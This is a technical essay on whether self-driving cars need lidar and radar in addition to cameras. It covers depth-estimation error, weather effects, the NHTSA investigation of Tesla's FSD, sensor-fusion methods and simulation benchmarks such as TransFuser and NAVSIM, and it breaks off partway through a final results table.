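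Car radar typically uses radio waves about 3.9 millimetres long. If an object approaches at 40 km/h, the frequency of its echo rises by about 5,700 cycles per second, so a radar can measure closing speed almost at once. But with waves this long, an antenna 10 cm wide can only distinguish objects that are at least about 2 degrees apart, or roughly 4 metres at a distance of 100 metres. A simple radar may therefore be unable to tell which lane a distant stopped car is in. Imaging radars, which use many more antenna elements, can distinguish objects that are closer together.

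| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun or oncoming headlights | Pixels saturate, and stray light hides faint objects | Little effect | No effect |
| Darkness | Needs headlights or street lighting | No effect | No effect |
| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Pulses weaken in both directions, and droplets return echoes | Little effect |
| Heavy rain or snow | Drops blur the view or cover the lens | Drops scatter or block pulses | Modest loss |
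| Dirt or ice on the sensor | Blocks the view | Blocks the pulses | Thin dirt matters little, but thick wet snow can block it |
| Fine detail | Best of the three | Good nearby, sparse far away | Poor |

Fog complicates the usual argument for lidar. Dolgov told Collison, the host of Cheeky Pint, that lidar can do better or worse than a camera in fog, depending on the size of the particles. Radar still returns a strong signal from cars that are "absolutely invisible" to the cameras on a foggy freeway. Dirt and ice on the sensors are partly a mechanical problem, and Dolgov said cars for cold climates need heating elements and a proper cleaning system.

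### Measuring distance with two cameras

Two cameras can find distance by triangulation. Suppose they point the same way, have a focal length of f pixels and stand a distance B apart, which engineers call the baseline. A point at distance Z, and at a sideways distance X from the left camera, appears at position fX/Z in the left image and f(X − B)/Z in the right one. The difference between the two positions, the disparity, is

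d = fB/Z, so Z = fB/d.

To measure d, software has to find the same point in both images, and its match will be slightly off. If the match is off by δ pixels, the distance is off by δ times the slope of Z with respect to d. That slope has size fB/d², which equals Z²/(fB), so

depth error ≈ Z² × δ / (f × B).

With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a baseline of 0.3 metres and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, the formula gives these results:

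| Distance | Disparity | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 30 pixels | 0.17 m |
| 50 m | 12 pixels | 1.0 m |
| 100 m | 6 pixels | 4.2 m |
| 250 m | 2.4 pixels | 26 m |

A lidar's error stays at a few centimetres at every distance in the table, as long as enough light returns to the sensor. The camera pair's error grows with the square of the distance, so it is 25 times larger at 100 metres than at 20.

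How much a distance error matters depends on the task. An error of 17 cm is harmless when a car has to stop for a child 20 metres ahead. On a motorway, a car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop, so an error of 4 metres at 100 metres still leaves room. Speed is harder to estimate. If a car estimates the distance to an object about 100 metres away twice, one second apart, and each estimate has an independent error of 4.2 metres, the closing speed it calculates is off by about 5.9 metres per second, or 21 km/h.

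Averaging over many frames reduces random errors, but not fixed ones. If heat or vibration turns one camera by a hundredth of a degree, every match shifts by 0.35 pixels, which is more than the matching error in the table, so the software has to keep re-estimating the cameras' alignment as the car drives.

### Distance from motion and familiar sizes

A single moving camera can also triangulate, using two frames taken at different times. If the car moves forward by m metres, a stationary point shifts in the image by about fXm/Z², where f is the focal length, X is the point's sideways distance and Z is its distance ahead. A point straight ahead has X = 0, so it does not shift. Triangulating a moving object also requires knowing its motion. A car ahead travelling at the same speed as the camera stays the same size in every frame, so the change between frames can't show whether it is 30 or 60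 metres away.

Miller recounts that Ernst Dickmanns's camera-guided Mercedes sedans in the 1990s measured distance by comparing frames. This worked for a vehicle they were slowly overtaking, but when another car cut in sharply, the software needed several frames to locate it, which was too slow at autobahn speed. Miller expects a milder version of the same delay in modern camera-only cars when they come over a hill toward a stopped vehicle.

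A car can sometimes judge when to brake without knowing the distance to another car, though. Suppose the other car's image is 36 pixels wide and grows to 40 pixels half a second later, a rate of 8 pixels per second. Dividing the new width by that rate gives 5 seconds, the time from the first frame to contact if the closing speed stays the same. The calculation uses neither the other car's actual width nor its distance.

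Familiar sizes are another cue. An object of height H that is h pixels tall in the image is at distance fH/h, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 2,000, a child 1.1 metres tall standing 20 metres away is 110 pixels tall. A network that treats the child as an adult 1.7 metres tall will estimate the distance as 31 metres. A third cue is where the object touches the road in the image, which gives a good estimate on flat ground but a wrong one when the road rises or dips.

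A network learns from examples how to combine these cues. It can be trained to estimate depths that match lidar measurements, or depths that correctly predict the next video frame. Either way it learns statistical regularities, such as how tall people usually are and how roads usually slope, so its estimates are least reliable for objects unlike those in the training data, such as an overturned lorry. A lidar pulse bounces off an overturned lorry as it would off an upright one, although software still has to interpret the points.

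### The case that cameras are enough

At Tesla's 2019 event, Karpathy argued that people drive by sight on roads designed for human vision. He told the audience that when they drove there, "you were not shooting lasers out of your eyes". He added that a large enough network trained on enough unusual situations could learn to use the information in camera images. Musk compared extra sensors to a collection of expensive appendices.

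Human drivers show that the light entering two eyes near the driver's seat carries enough information for ordinary driving. In good light, camera hardware is not obviously worse than human eyes. A person with normal sight can resolve about one arcminute, and each pixel of the camera described above covers 1.7 arcminutes. Many US states license drivers who can resolve only two arcminutes. A car can also have cameras on every side, and fatigue doesn't affect them.

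Miller replies that people also hear sirens and feel the tyres slip, and that human eyes have separate cells for low light, which cameras can't yet match. The first point is weak against Tesla's present system, whose inputs include audio and the car's own motion. Night vision is a better objection because it concerns the information that reaches the network. His third objection is that people are poor drivers, with about 1.19 million road deaths a year worldwide. Many of those deaths come from drink-driving, distraction and speeding, which a computer could avoid without any new sensor. Still, the human example doesn't show that cameras are enough for driving much more safely than an attentive person.

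Elluswamy's claim that the cameras already have enough information comes from his talk at the ScaledML conference on 29 January 2026. He called self-driving "not a sensor problem" in that talk, according to New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy's 'need AI, not sensors' claim*.

In the talk transcribed in *Ashok Elluswamy* (2026), the input is a 30-second history from eight 5-megapixel cameras running at 36 frames a second, or about 43 billion pixel values. Elluswamy put this at roughly two billion tokens, the units a network processes. From these the network must produce two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. He called learning which tokens matter "very difficult", because the network can pick up all kinds of spurious correlations.

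He also showed that Tesla's driving network can reconstruct the scene around the car in 3D from video. It uses a version of Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs. He said standard versions can take half an hour per scene, while Tesla's takes a few hundred milliseconds. This is good evidence that networks can extract a great deal of geometry from images. But he gave no figures for the reconstruction's accuracy, and the number of tokens isn't evidence that the images contain what the car needs, since a car in thick fog receives just as many.

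### What more computing can recover

Elluswamy's claim does not distinguish between information that may be hard to extract from the images and information that may never have reached the sensor. Computing can help extract the former, but a network can only estimate the latter from other evidence.

As distance increases in fog, a car can go from being faint in a camera image to being impossible for software to recover. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its original value, so if visibility is 100 metres, contrast at distance Z metres is 0.05^(Z/100) of the original. Suppose a camera records 4,096 levels of brightness, and a dark car differs from its background by 1,000 levels in clear air. At 150 metres in this fog, the difference is 11 levels, which is faint but spread over many pixels, so a well-trained network might detect it. At 300 metres,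 the difference is about an eighth of a level, and the camera's own noise is so much larger that even a bigger network would not find the car in that image.

If ordinary image-processing software converts the 4,096 levels into 256 before the network receives them, each new level covers 16 old ones, and the 11-level difference at 150 metres may disappear. This conversion is a hand-designed summary that can permanently lose information, and removing it fits Sutton's advice. Tesla says it has a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates degradation from glare. Judging by the name, the network may read the sensor's values before the usual processing, in which case it could well recover faint detail.

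Software can't recover detail from a saturated pixel. Once a pixel has reached its maximum, it records the same value whether or not there is a truck in front of the sun. A shorter exposure would help, but the camera has to set it before taking the picture. Glare, which is stray light inside the lens, can hide an object even when the pixels aren't saturated, because random variation in a photon count grows with the square root of the count. If an object changes a pixel's count by 100 photons against a background of 1,000, the change is about three times the random variation. If glare adds 100,000 photons, the variation rises to about 318 and the change is only a third of it. Averaging 100 pixels makes the object visible again if it covers that many, so a truck may still be detectable when a bicycle is not.

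Software can also recover information from earlier video frames. A network that tracked a cyclist before sun glare hid them can estimate where the cyclist is a second later. The estimate gets worse with time, and earlier frames don't help with someone who first appears during the glare.

### Pseudo-lidar and detection scores

*Pseudo-LiDAR from Visual Depth Estimation* (Wang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) gave clear evidence that researchers had mistaken information that was hard to extract for information that was missing. Camera-only programs were then far behind lidar at detecting objects in 3D. The paper argued that most of the gap came from how programs represented depth, while most people blamed poor depth estimates.

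The pseudo-lidar method first estimates the depth of every pixel from a stereo pair. It then uses each pixel's direction and depth to place it as a point in 3D space, and runs a detector designed for lidar on the resulting point cloud. On KITTI, a German data set recorded in daylight, this raised detection accuracy within 30 metres from 22% to 74% without any change of sensor. In a flat depth image, a convolutional network blends a pedestrian's edge with a wall 20 metres behind it because the two are adjacent, but in the point cloud they are far apart.

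This result is encouraging for supporters of cameras, but it doesn't fit neatly with the Bitter Lesson, because the improvement came from a representation that people chose. In a follow-up, the same group worked on the method's main weakness, distant objects. They retrained the stereo network to minimize errors in distance instead of disparity, and added a very sparse lidar to correct the remaining bias.

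In later work, networks learned to convert images into a 3D layout. Researchers often compare systems on nuScenes, a data set recorded in Boston and Singapore by cars that each carried six cameras, one lidar and five radars. Half of the 100-point nuScenes score depends on how many real objects a detector finds and how few false ones it reports. The other half depends on errors in position, size, direction, speed and the object's state, such as whether a car is parked. FCOS3D, BEVFormer and StreamPETR use only cameras, TransFusion-L uses only lidar, and BEVFusion uses both.

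| Detector | Sensors | Score | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D (2021) | Cameras | 42.8 | 0.69 m |
| BEVFormer (2022) | Cameras | 56.9 | 0.58 m |
| StreamPETR (2023) | Cameras | 67.6 | 0.47 m |
| TransFusion-L (2022) | Lidar | 70.2 | 0.26 m |
| BEVFusion (2022) | Cameras and lidar | 72.9 | 0.26 m |

Over these two years, camera-only detectors gained 25 points and came within three points of a strong lidar detector, as we would expect if Elluswamy is right. The gap in position error narrowed more slowly, and StreamPETR's average error was still nearly twice that of the lidar detector. Newer detectors of both kinds have since scored higher.

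The benchmark is also lenient towards both cameras and lidar. It scores car detections only within 50 metres, where the stereo formula gives an error of about 1 metre, and it counts a detection as at least partly correct if the predicted centre is within 4 metres of the true one. It therefore provides little evidence about the distances at which cameras do worst. It also excludes objects that no lidar or radar point touched, so some of lidar's misses aren't counted. The camera networks learned from boxes that people had placed with the help of lidar.

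### Waymo's reply

Thirumalai told Axios that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with one or more of them removed. This is the right kind of comparison, but he gave no figures. Experiments that remove a sensor from a whole driving system matter more, because better visibility doesn't necessarily mean better driving.

In Dolgov's best-known example, lidars on the edges of the car detected the moving feet of a pedestrian behind a bus. Collison suggested that such a person "does not exist in pixel space", but in daylight a camera mounted as low as those lidars might have recorded the same feet. The example therefore shows that a sensor's position matters as well as its type. The case for lidar would be stronger at night, with little light under the bus.

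Miller describes another case, in which a Waymo robotaxi met dense fog in San Francisco, found a safe place to pull over and suspended the trip. Miller thinks a car that relied on vision could not have proceeded at all. The Waymo's extra sensors let it reach the kerb safely, but its software determined that it should not continue.

Miller's evidence against cameras also includes two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot drove into the sides of white trailers against a bright sky. Both cars also had radar, which Tesla only began to remove in 2021. Radar software has often ignored objects that aren't moving along the road, because bridges and signs return the same signal. A trailer crossing the road can look like one of them. The crashes are evidence against cameras, but they also show that a second sensor may not help if software discards its readings.

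### The investigation of Tesla in low visibility

The largest public inquiry into camera-only driving is a defect investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's supervised driving system. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

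NHTSA had identified nine crashes by 18 March 2026, when it moved its investigation from the preliminary stage to an engineering analysis. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, Tesla's FSD either failed to detect conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

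Tesla began work on an update to its detection of poor visibility on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA was also concerned that gaps in Tesla's data had led to under-reporting, and planned to examine six more recent incidents. The new stage of the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes it as the step that typically precedes a recall.

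NHTSA is investigating whether the software detects when the cameras can't see well and warns the driver in time, which is a narrower question than whether the car lacks sensors. An image washed out by glare or fog usually contains evidence that it is washed out, so better training could improve the warnings, and to that extent Elluswamy's description fits. But a warning doesn't help the cameras see a vehicle that has disappeared from view. A driverless car has nobody to warn, so it would have to slow down or stop, as the Waymo did, or carry a sensor that still works. It is also impossible to calculate how often the failure occurs from nine crashes without knowing how many miles were driven in such conditions.

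Miller reports that Tesla put a radar back into its newer hardware in late 2023. But the agency describes FSD as relying "exclusively" on cameras, and Elluswamy's list of inputs does not include radar. If some cars do have one, FSD does not appear to use it for driving.

NHTSA then sent Tesla a 24-question letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), on 2 July. The agency asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of vision-only sensing. The letter doesn't reveal what the document contains. NHTSA also asked how photon counting works and whether it would have helped in the nine crashes. It asked why Tesla changed its degraded-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. Another question was what Tesla gave up when it reduced false braking in poor visibility,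 since fewer needless stops can mean more missed hazards.

The analysis was still open as of the most recent public filing, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those about photon counting, the radar document and the individual crashes. Tesla still had until 12 August to answer a question about how far away its sensors can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

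## What happens when lidar is added to a learned driver

Lidar can measure things the cameras miss, but it may not improve the driving, because software still has to combine its readings with the cameras'. Musk's best-known argument against extra sensors concerns this step, called fusion. The strength of his argument depends on the fusion method. Engineers first used hand-written rules, then filters, and later networks that learn how to combine the readings.

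### Priority rules and filters

The simplest way to combine sensors is a list of priority rules. An engineer might write that the car should brake for a stationary radar echo only if the camera also detects an obstacle there. Each rule is a guess about which sensor to trust in a given situation. Three sensors that each report a hazard or no hazard can produce eight combinations. With four kinds of weather, by day and by night, the engineer has 64 cases to settle.

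A probabilistic filter replaces most of these rules with arithmetic. Each sensor supplies an estimate z and a typical error σ, and the filter averages the estimates with weights of 1/σ². For two sensors:

combined estimate = (z₁/σ₁² + z₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

combined error = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose a camera puts the car ahead at 50 metres with a typical error of 2 metres, and a radar puts it at 46 metres with an error of 0.5 metres. The radar gets 16 times the camera's weight, so the combined estimate is 46.2 metres, with an error of 0.49 metres. That is slightly better than the radar alone, although the two readings differed by 4 metres. The Kalman filter, the standard version of this method, repeats the calculation many times a second. It also projects its previous estimate forward in time and treats the result as another uncertain reading.

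The formulas assume that the sensors' errors are independent, that the engineers know σ, and that both readings come from the same object. If the last assumption is false, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the camera locates a car 100 metres ahead with an error of 4 metres, and the radar detects a bridge at 40 metres with an error of 0.5 metres. If the software matches the bridge's echo to the car, the filter puts the car at 40.9 metres, with an estimated error of only half a metre.

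Engineers usually guard against this with a gate, a test that rejects pairs of readings too far apart to come from one object. A 60-metre gap is about 15 times what these errors would normally produce, so the gate would reject the pair. But the car still has to decide whether to brake for something at 40 metres that only the radar detects, and the filter again needs a priority rule to settle that.

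### Musk's argument about conflicting sensors

In August 2025 Musk wrote that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention", and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He said Tesla had turned off its radars to make its cars safer, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025). He also said sensor conflict was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways, but Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024.

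Tesla began removing radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in May 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022. Its engineers reportedly tried to persuade Musk to keep it. In October 2022 Tesla announced that it would also drop its ultrasonic sensors, which use pulses of sound to measure the distance to nearby objects and mainly help with parking. Tesla planned to replace them with a camera-based network, and for a while it delivered cars without some of the parking features.

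Musk defended the removal of radar in 2021 in private messages to Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek. "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise," he wrote. But he conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", and said that no such radar existed. Lambert sent him examples and got no reply. The concession weakens the later argument that disagreement between sensors makes a car less safe. A high-resolution radar would be wrong less often, but it would still sometimes disagree with the cameras, so better resolution wouldn't help if disagreement itself were the problem.

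Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Electrek, replied to Musk that filters already combine readings from noisy sensors into a better estimate than any one sensor could give. That is true of the car at 46 metres, but not of the examples Karpathy gave at a computer-vision conference in June 2021. In one, Tesla's software repeatedly lost and regained the radar track of a car that was braking hard. In another, it matched radar echoes from a bridge to the car ahead and slowed down for no good reason. Given that radar and software, removing the radar may well have been sensible.

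So Musk's question is a good one for priority rules, and for filters when objects are mismatched. It fits learned fusion less well, because a network like Waymo's has no separate step where one sensor overrides the others. Dolgov told his Startup School audience that Waymo's sensors are "not backups to each other", Electrek reported. TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can't support fully autonomous driving systems* describes one of his examples, in which a tree branch caught in a Waymo car's wipers and covered a camera lens, and the car used its other sensors to drive itself back to the depot. If a fixed rule had given cameras priority, the car would presumably have stopped where it was.

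A network can still learn to combine its sensors badly, though, and that is something experiments can test.

### How TransFuser combines images and lidar

In *TransFuser* (2022), Chitta, Prakash and colleagues built an end-to-end driver for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and compared several ways of adding lidar to it, including their own.

1. Three cameras, facing forward and 60 degrees to either side, supply one wide image of 704 by 160 pixels.
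2. The software sorts the lidar points from a 32-metre square in front of the car into a grid of 12.5-centimetre cells, seen from above. For each cell it counts the points at or below ground level and the points above it.
3. Two convolutional networks process the image and the grid separately. At four stages along the way, the software condenses their features into 110 image patches and 64 lidar patches.
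4. At each of these stages, a transformer compares all 174 patches with one another and adds the result back into both networks.
5. At the end, each network produces a list of 512 numbers, and the software adds the two lists together. A small network turns the sum into four points along the car's future path, and conventional controllers convert these into steering, throttle and brake.

The comparison in step 4 uses attention. The transformer uses learned matrices to compute a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ for each patch i. The weight that patch i gives to patch j is proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d), where d is the number of entries in each query and key, and the weights add up to one. Patch i receives the weighted average of all the values. Suppose patch i is a lidar patch that contains a crossing car, and qᵢ·kⱼ/√d is 2 for an image patch with a traffic light and 0 for each of two patches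 of sky. If these are the only three patches compared, the traffic light gets a weight of about 79% and each patch of sky about 11%.

The transformer recomputes these weights for every frame, so nobody has to decide in advance how much to trust each sensor. If glare washes out part of the image, the weights can shift towards the lidar, provided the training data contained enough glare for the network to learn this. People still chose how to prepare the lidar data, such as the cell size, the two height levels and the 32-metre limit. That limit prevents the network from using lidar at the distances where it has the greatest advantage over cameras.

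A rule-based program with full access to the simulator's internal state drove the car for 228,000 frames, and the network learned to predict the car's path. The network also had to predict depth, road layout, the positions of vehicles and the type of object at each pixel.

### One lidar combined in three ways

Chitta and colleagues compared TransFuser with a camera-only version that replaces the lidar grid with a fixed grid of coordinates and keeps the rest of the network the same. They also tested two other ways of adding lidar. Late fusion runs the image and lidar networks separately and adds their outputs at the end. Geometric fusion lets each lidar cell exchange features only with the pixels that show the same spot.

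The main measure, the driving score, is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each mistake. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 90% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 37.8.

| System | Score on the researchers' routes | Score on secret leaderboard routes |
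|---|---|---|
| Camera-only twin | 37.3 | 45.2 |
| Late fusion | 22.5 | 26.1 |
| Geometric fusion | 27.3 | 41.7 |
| TransFuser | 47.3 | 61.2 |

Two of the three ways of adding lidar made the car drive worse than it did without lidar. Musk's conclusion can therefore hold even when a network learns how to combine the sensor data. But the same lidar raised the score by 10 to 16 points when the network could combine the data more freely, so the lidar can't have been the problem.

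The researchers say this happened because a car at a junction has to relate nearby traffic to a traffic light farther away, but geometric fusion links only features from the same spot. Geometric fusion builds in a correct fact, that a pixel and a lidar point in the same direction usually belong to the same object. It still performed worse than a more general method that had to learn such links, as Sutton would predict. The same fact is more useful for detecting objects. BEVFusion, for instance, aligns its features by geometry and did very well on nuScenes.

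The size of the gain is less certain than it appears in the table. Each figure there comes from averaging the outputs of three networks, which helped TransFuser more than the version without lidar. On the researchers' routes, single networks from the first training run scored 42.2 without lidar and 42.5 with it. On the secret routes, they scored 42.4 without lidar and 50.6 with it. Scores also vary a lot by chance. One trained TransFuser network, tested three times on the same routes, scored between 44 and 59.

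The study also tests a rule that lets lidar override the learned driver. TransFuser sometimes stops and never starts again, so after 55 seconds at a standstill a hand-written routine makes it creep forward, unless the lidar detects something in a small rectangle ahead. The researchers tried applying this lidar check all the time. On their own routes, where they had tuned the size of the rectangle, it raised the score of a single TransFuser network from 42.5 to 49.5. On the secret routes, for which it had not been tuned, it lowered the score from 50.6 to 41.9, a drop about as large as the gain from learned fusion. The score fell because the car failed to finish more often, even though it made fewer mistakes.

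### Learning from the wrong cue

Even a good fusion method can't protect a network from misleading training data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2019) introduced the term "causal confusion" and describes two networks that learn to brake from recordings of a human driver. One receives a view that includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same view with the dashboard covered. The first network predicts the recorded braking better because the light shows when the driver is braking. But it is useless on the road, because the light doesn't come on until the car is already braking.

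In experiments with simple control tasks and Atari games, researchers gave networks the expert's previous action as an extra input. The networks became better at predicting the expert's actions but worse at the task. The extra input was accurate, and it wouldn't have harmed a network that didn't use it. Radar could have a similar effect if a network learned to follow the speed of the car ahead and neglect other reasons for braking, but this is only conjecture.

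*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) traced a related problem to the program that demonstrates good driving in CARLA. The program has the position of every road user, including those hidden from the car's sensors. When it brakes for a hidden pedestrian, the network that learns from it gets an example of braking with no visible cause, which it can only link to something irrelevant. The researchers changed the program to react only to what the network's cameras could show and to brake more cautiously. This raised the network's driving score on a set of long routes from 22.5 to 34.1, with the same architecture and amount of data.

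The learner also used its navigation input, a point on the route some distance ahead, as a shortcut. If the point lay in the next lane, the car steered straight for it, whatever was in the way. Nguyen and colleagues partly fixed this by feeding the point into the network earlier, where it could interact with information about the scene, and the score rose to 40.7. Giving the network more input, the previous and following points, was also part of the fix and raised the score to 42.1.

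### When a coarser picture drives better

Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, found a case where a planner did better with less input. Their driver, BevAD, converts images from six cameras into a 100-by-100 grid of features seen from above. The planner attends to the cells of this grid, and the researchers call each item it can attend to a scene token.

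To reduce the number of tokens, they first hid the outer 20% of the grid on the left and on the right, leaving 100 by 60 cells. Then they merged square blocks of cells into single tokens and compressed the contents. They tested each version on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes with one difficult situation each. A route counts as a success if the car completes it without an infraction. The open-loop error is the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one.

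| Scene tokens | Closed-loop success | Open-loop error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| 100 × 60 | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
| 50 × 30 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| 25 × 15 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| 20 × 12 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

Cutting the tokens from 10,000 to 375 raised the success rate by 21 percentage points and left the open-loop error almost unchanged. With 220 routes, chance typically moves a success rate by 3 or 4 points, so the improvement is much too large to be luck, and so is the drop when the researchers cut further, to 240 tokens.

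Merging cells can't add information, so the gain must come from how the network learned to use the grid. Holtz and colleagues suspect causal confusion. In the version with 10,000 tokens, the planner's attention peaked sharply at distant spots that were often hidden or irrelevant, as if it had memorised landmarks from the training routes. In a test that supports this, they trained the network on the full grid and masked the outer cells only while it drove. Its success rate rose from 36.4% to 41.4%, so those cells had been making its driving worse.

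This experiment varied the resolution of camera features and did not use lidar, so it can't show that lidar confuses a planner. It does show that detail useful for one task can harm another. Finding a cyclist mostly requires features from near the cyclist, so a finer grid helps. But planning draws on the whole scene, and every extra token gives the planner another chance to learn a coincidental pattern. A new sensor that adds thousands of tokens could cause the same problem, and the same kind of bottleneck might fix it. The experiment also shows that an open-loop test can reveal little about such a failure, since the best and worst rows above 240 tokens differ by 10 centimetres or less.

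### Neglected sensors and added delay

Another risk is that the network never properly learns to use one of its inputs. Weiyao Wang, Du Tran and Matt Feiszli studied this outside driving, in *What Makes Training Multi-Modal Classification Networks Hard?* (2020), with a network that recognised human actions in video clips. Its accuracy fell from 72.6% with images alone to 71.4% when they added the soundtrack. They found that networks learn, and overfit, different kinds of input at different speeds, so one training schedule doesn't suit them all. When they adjusted how strongly each input influenced the training, adding the soundtrack improved accuracy.

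Suppose the correct braking force for a car is 10, and its network adds a contribution from the camera to one from the lidar. The lidar data are easier to learn from at first, so the lidar part soon supplies 9. The remaining error is only 1, so training raises the camera part's contribution to 1 and then stops improving it. The car brakes correctly until mud covers the lidar, and then it brakes with a force of 1. Developers can reduce this risk by blanking out each sensor at random during training, so that the network learns to brake correctly with either one alone.

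Data from extra sensors also takes time to process. Chitta and colleagues measured 27.6 milliseconds per frame for TransFuser, 23.5 for late fusion and 43.5 for geometric fusion, which must match pixels to lidar cells. In a newer, smaller system described below, lidar added 1.7 milliseconds. A car at 40 km/h travels 2 centimetres in that time. Processing delay is therefore a weak argument against lidar itself, though an inefficient fusion method can use up time the car needs.

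Some apparent conflict between sensors can also come from timing. If a camera and a lidar record an approaching car 7 milliseconds apart and the distance is closing at 30 metres per second, their measurements differ by 21 centimetres even if both are perfect. In *4DLidarOpen*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) aligned the cameras and lidars on their test car to within 1.4 milliseconds, which would limit the difference to about 4 centimetres.

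Measuring speed directly can also make detection faster. One lidar in that project measures how fast each point is approaching or receding. In a test with a rolling traffic cone, software that used these speeds detected the cone in the first frame, while a version without them needed eight frames. At ten frames a second, the difference is 0.7 seconds, or almost 8 metres at 40 km/h. With a pedestrian who darted out, the difference was a single frame. On the project's larger data set, Qian and colleagues removed only the speed channel and kept the lidar and network the same. Average detection precision fell from 28.8% to 21.6%, and for pedestrians from 48% to 18%. The ablation is very clean, but both versions used lidar, and the lidar manufacturer Hesai co-wrote the paper.

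### Sensor ablations in simulation

The most useful sensor ablation of a whole driving system comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who trained an updated TransFuser on 73 hours of simulated driving with different sets of sensors. They trained it three times with each set, and the figures below are averages over those runs. In all four rows, the cameras cover 360 degrees and the image network is the same size.

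| Sensors | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success | Score on long routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 91.6 | 79.5% | 43 |
| Cameras and lidar | 94.7 | 85.6% | 52 |
| Cameras and radar | 94.2 | 85.3% | 52 |
| Cameras, lidar and radar | 95.0 | 84.3% | 54 |

Adding either lidar or radar raised the success rate by about 6 percentage points and the score on long routes by 9. The long-route gain is more certain for radar, because its three training runs agreed closely, while those with lidar varied by about 7 points. Adding both sensors was little better than adding one. Using both gave the highest driving scores but a slightly lower success rate than adding lidar alone, and both differences are within the variation between runs. Perhaps lidar and radar help in much the same way in this simulator, by supplying the distances that the cameras lack.

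The paper's best system also uses all three kinds of sensor and scores 62 on the long routes, but two other changes contributed to that score. Narrowing the cameras' view from 360 to 140 degrees raised the score from 54 to 57, although it lowered the success rate on the short routes. A larger image network added 5 points. The changes to the demonstrating program had raised an earlier version's score by more than 11 points, more than either sensor did.

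The demonstrations probably also make lidar and radar look less useful than they could be. The demonstrating program ignores road users that the cameras couldn't show, including those hidden by darkness or weather. If fog hides a stopped car from the cameras, the program doesn't react to it until the cameras could show it. A learner with radar may receive a strong echo from that car, but its training data contain no example of braking for such an echo.

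In another simulated comparison, lidar helped much less. In *WZPlanner*, Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to navigate roadworks, where cones and barriers override the painted lanes. Their design applies the argument that an extra input need never hurt. If f is the camera's features and E the lidar's, the network uses f + g × E, where g is a list of 256 adjustable numbers that all start at zero. The network with lidar therefore starts out behaving exactly like the camera network, and training adds lidar data only where that reduces the error.

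On 211 routes in CARLA, the driving score was 63.0 with the camera and 64.4 with lidar added. The success rate rose from 31.3% to 34.3%, but the number of collisions rose from 45 to 47. In five of the six simulated towns, the difference in score averaged 1.1 points and was not statistically significant. In the sixth it was 3.6 points.

However, the "camera" car also had a lidar. In both versions, a separate lidar controlled the speed through a fixed formula. If the nearest obstacle in the car's path is d metres away, the speed limit is √(4(d − 3)) metres per second, up to a maximum of 8.9. For an obstacle at 15 metres, the limit is 6.9 metres per second. The experiment therefore tests whether lidar helps a network choose a path through roadworks, but not whether it helps a car stop in time, because both versions relied on lidar for that.

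Sahu and colleagues also tested the two networks on real recordings. They measured F1, which combines the share of predicted lines that are correct with the share of real lines that the network finds. Lidar raised F1 for the edges of roadworks from 0.509 to 0.549 and lowered it for lane markings from 0.895 to 0.882. F1 for the car's path was 0.990 with or without lidar. Lidar plausibly helps more with roadworks because barriers stand up from the road, while lane markings are flat paint. But the test used 773 frames from a single night-time drive, so the small loss on lane markings may be particular to that drive.

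### Camera-only planners on real recordings

NAVSIM uses real driving data on a larger scale. A system receives sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive and plans the next four seconds. The benchmark then simulates the car following that plan while the other road users move as they did in the recording. It scores the plan from 0 to 100 based on collisions, staying on the road, progress, safety margins and comfort. Human drivers score 94.5.

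The table combines results from Wozniak, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PRIX*, with the score of TransFuser's camera-only twin, which Nguyen and colleagues report.

| Planner | Sensors | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser's camera-only twin | Cameras | 83.8 |
| TransFuser | Cameras and lidar | 84.0 |
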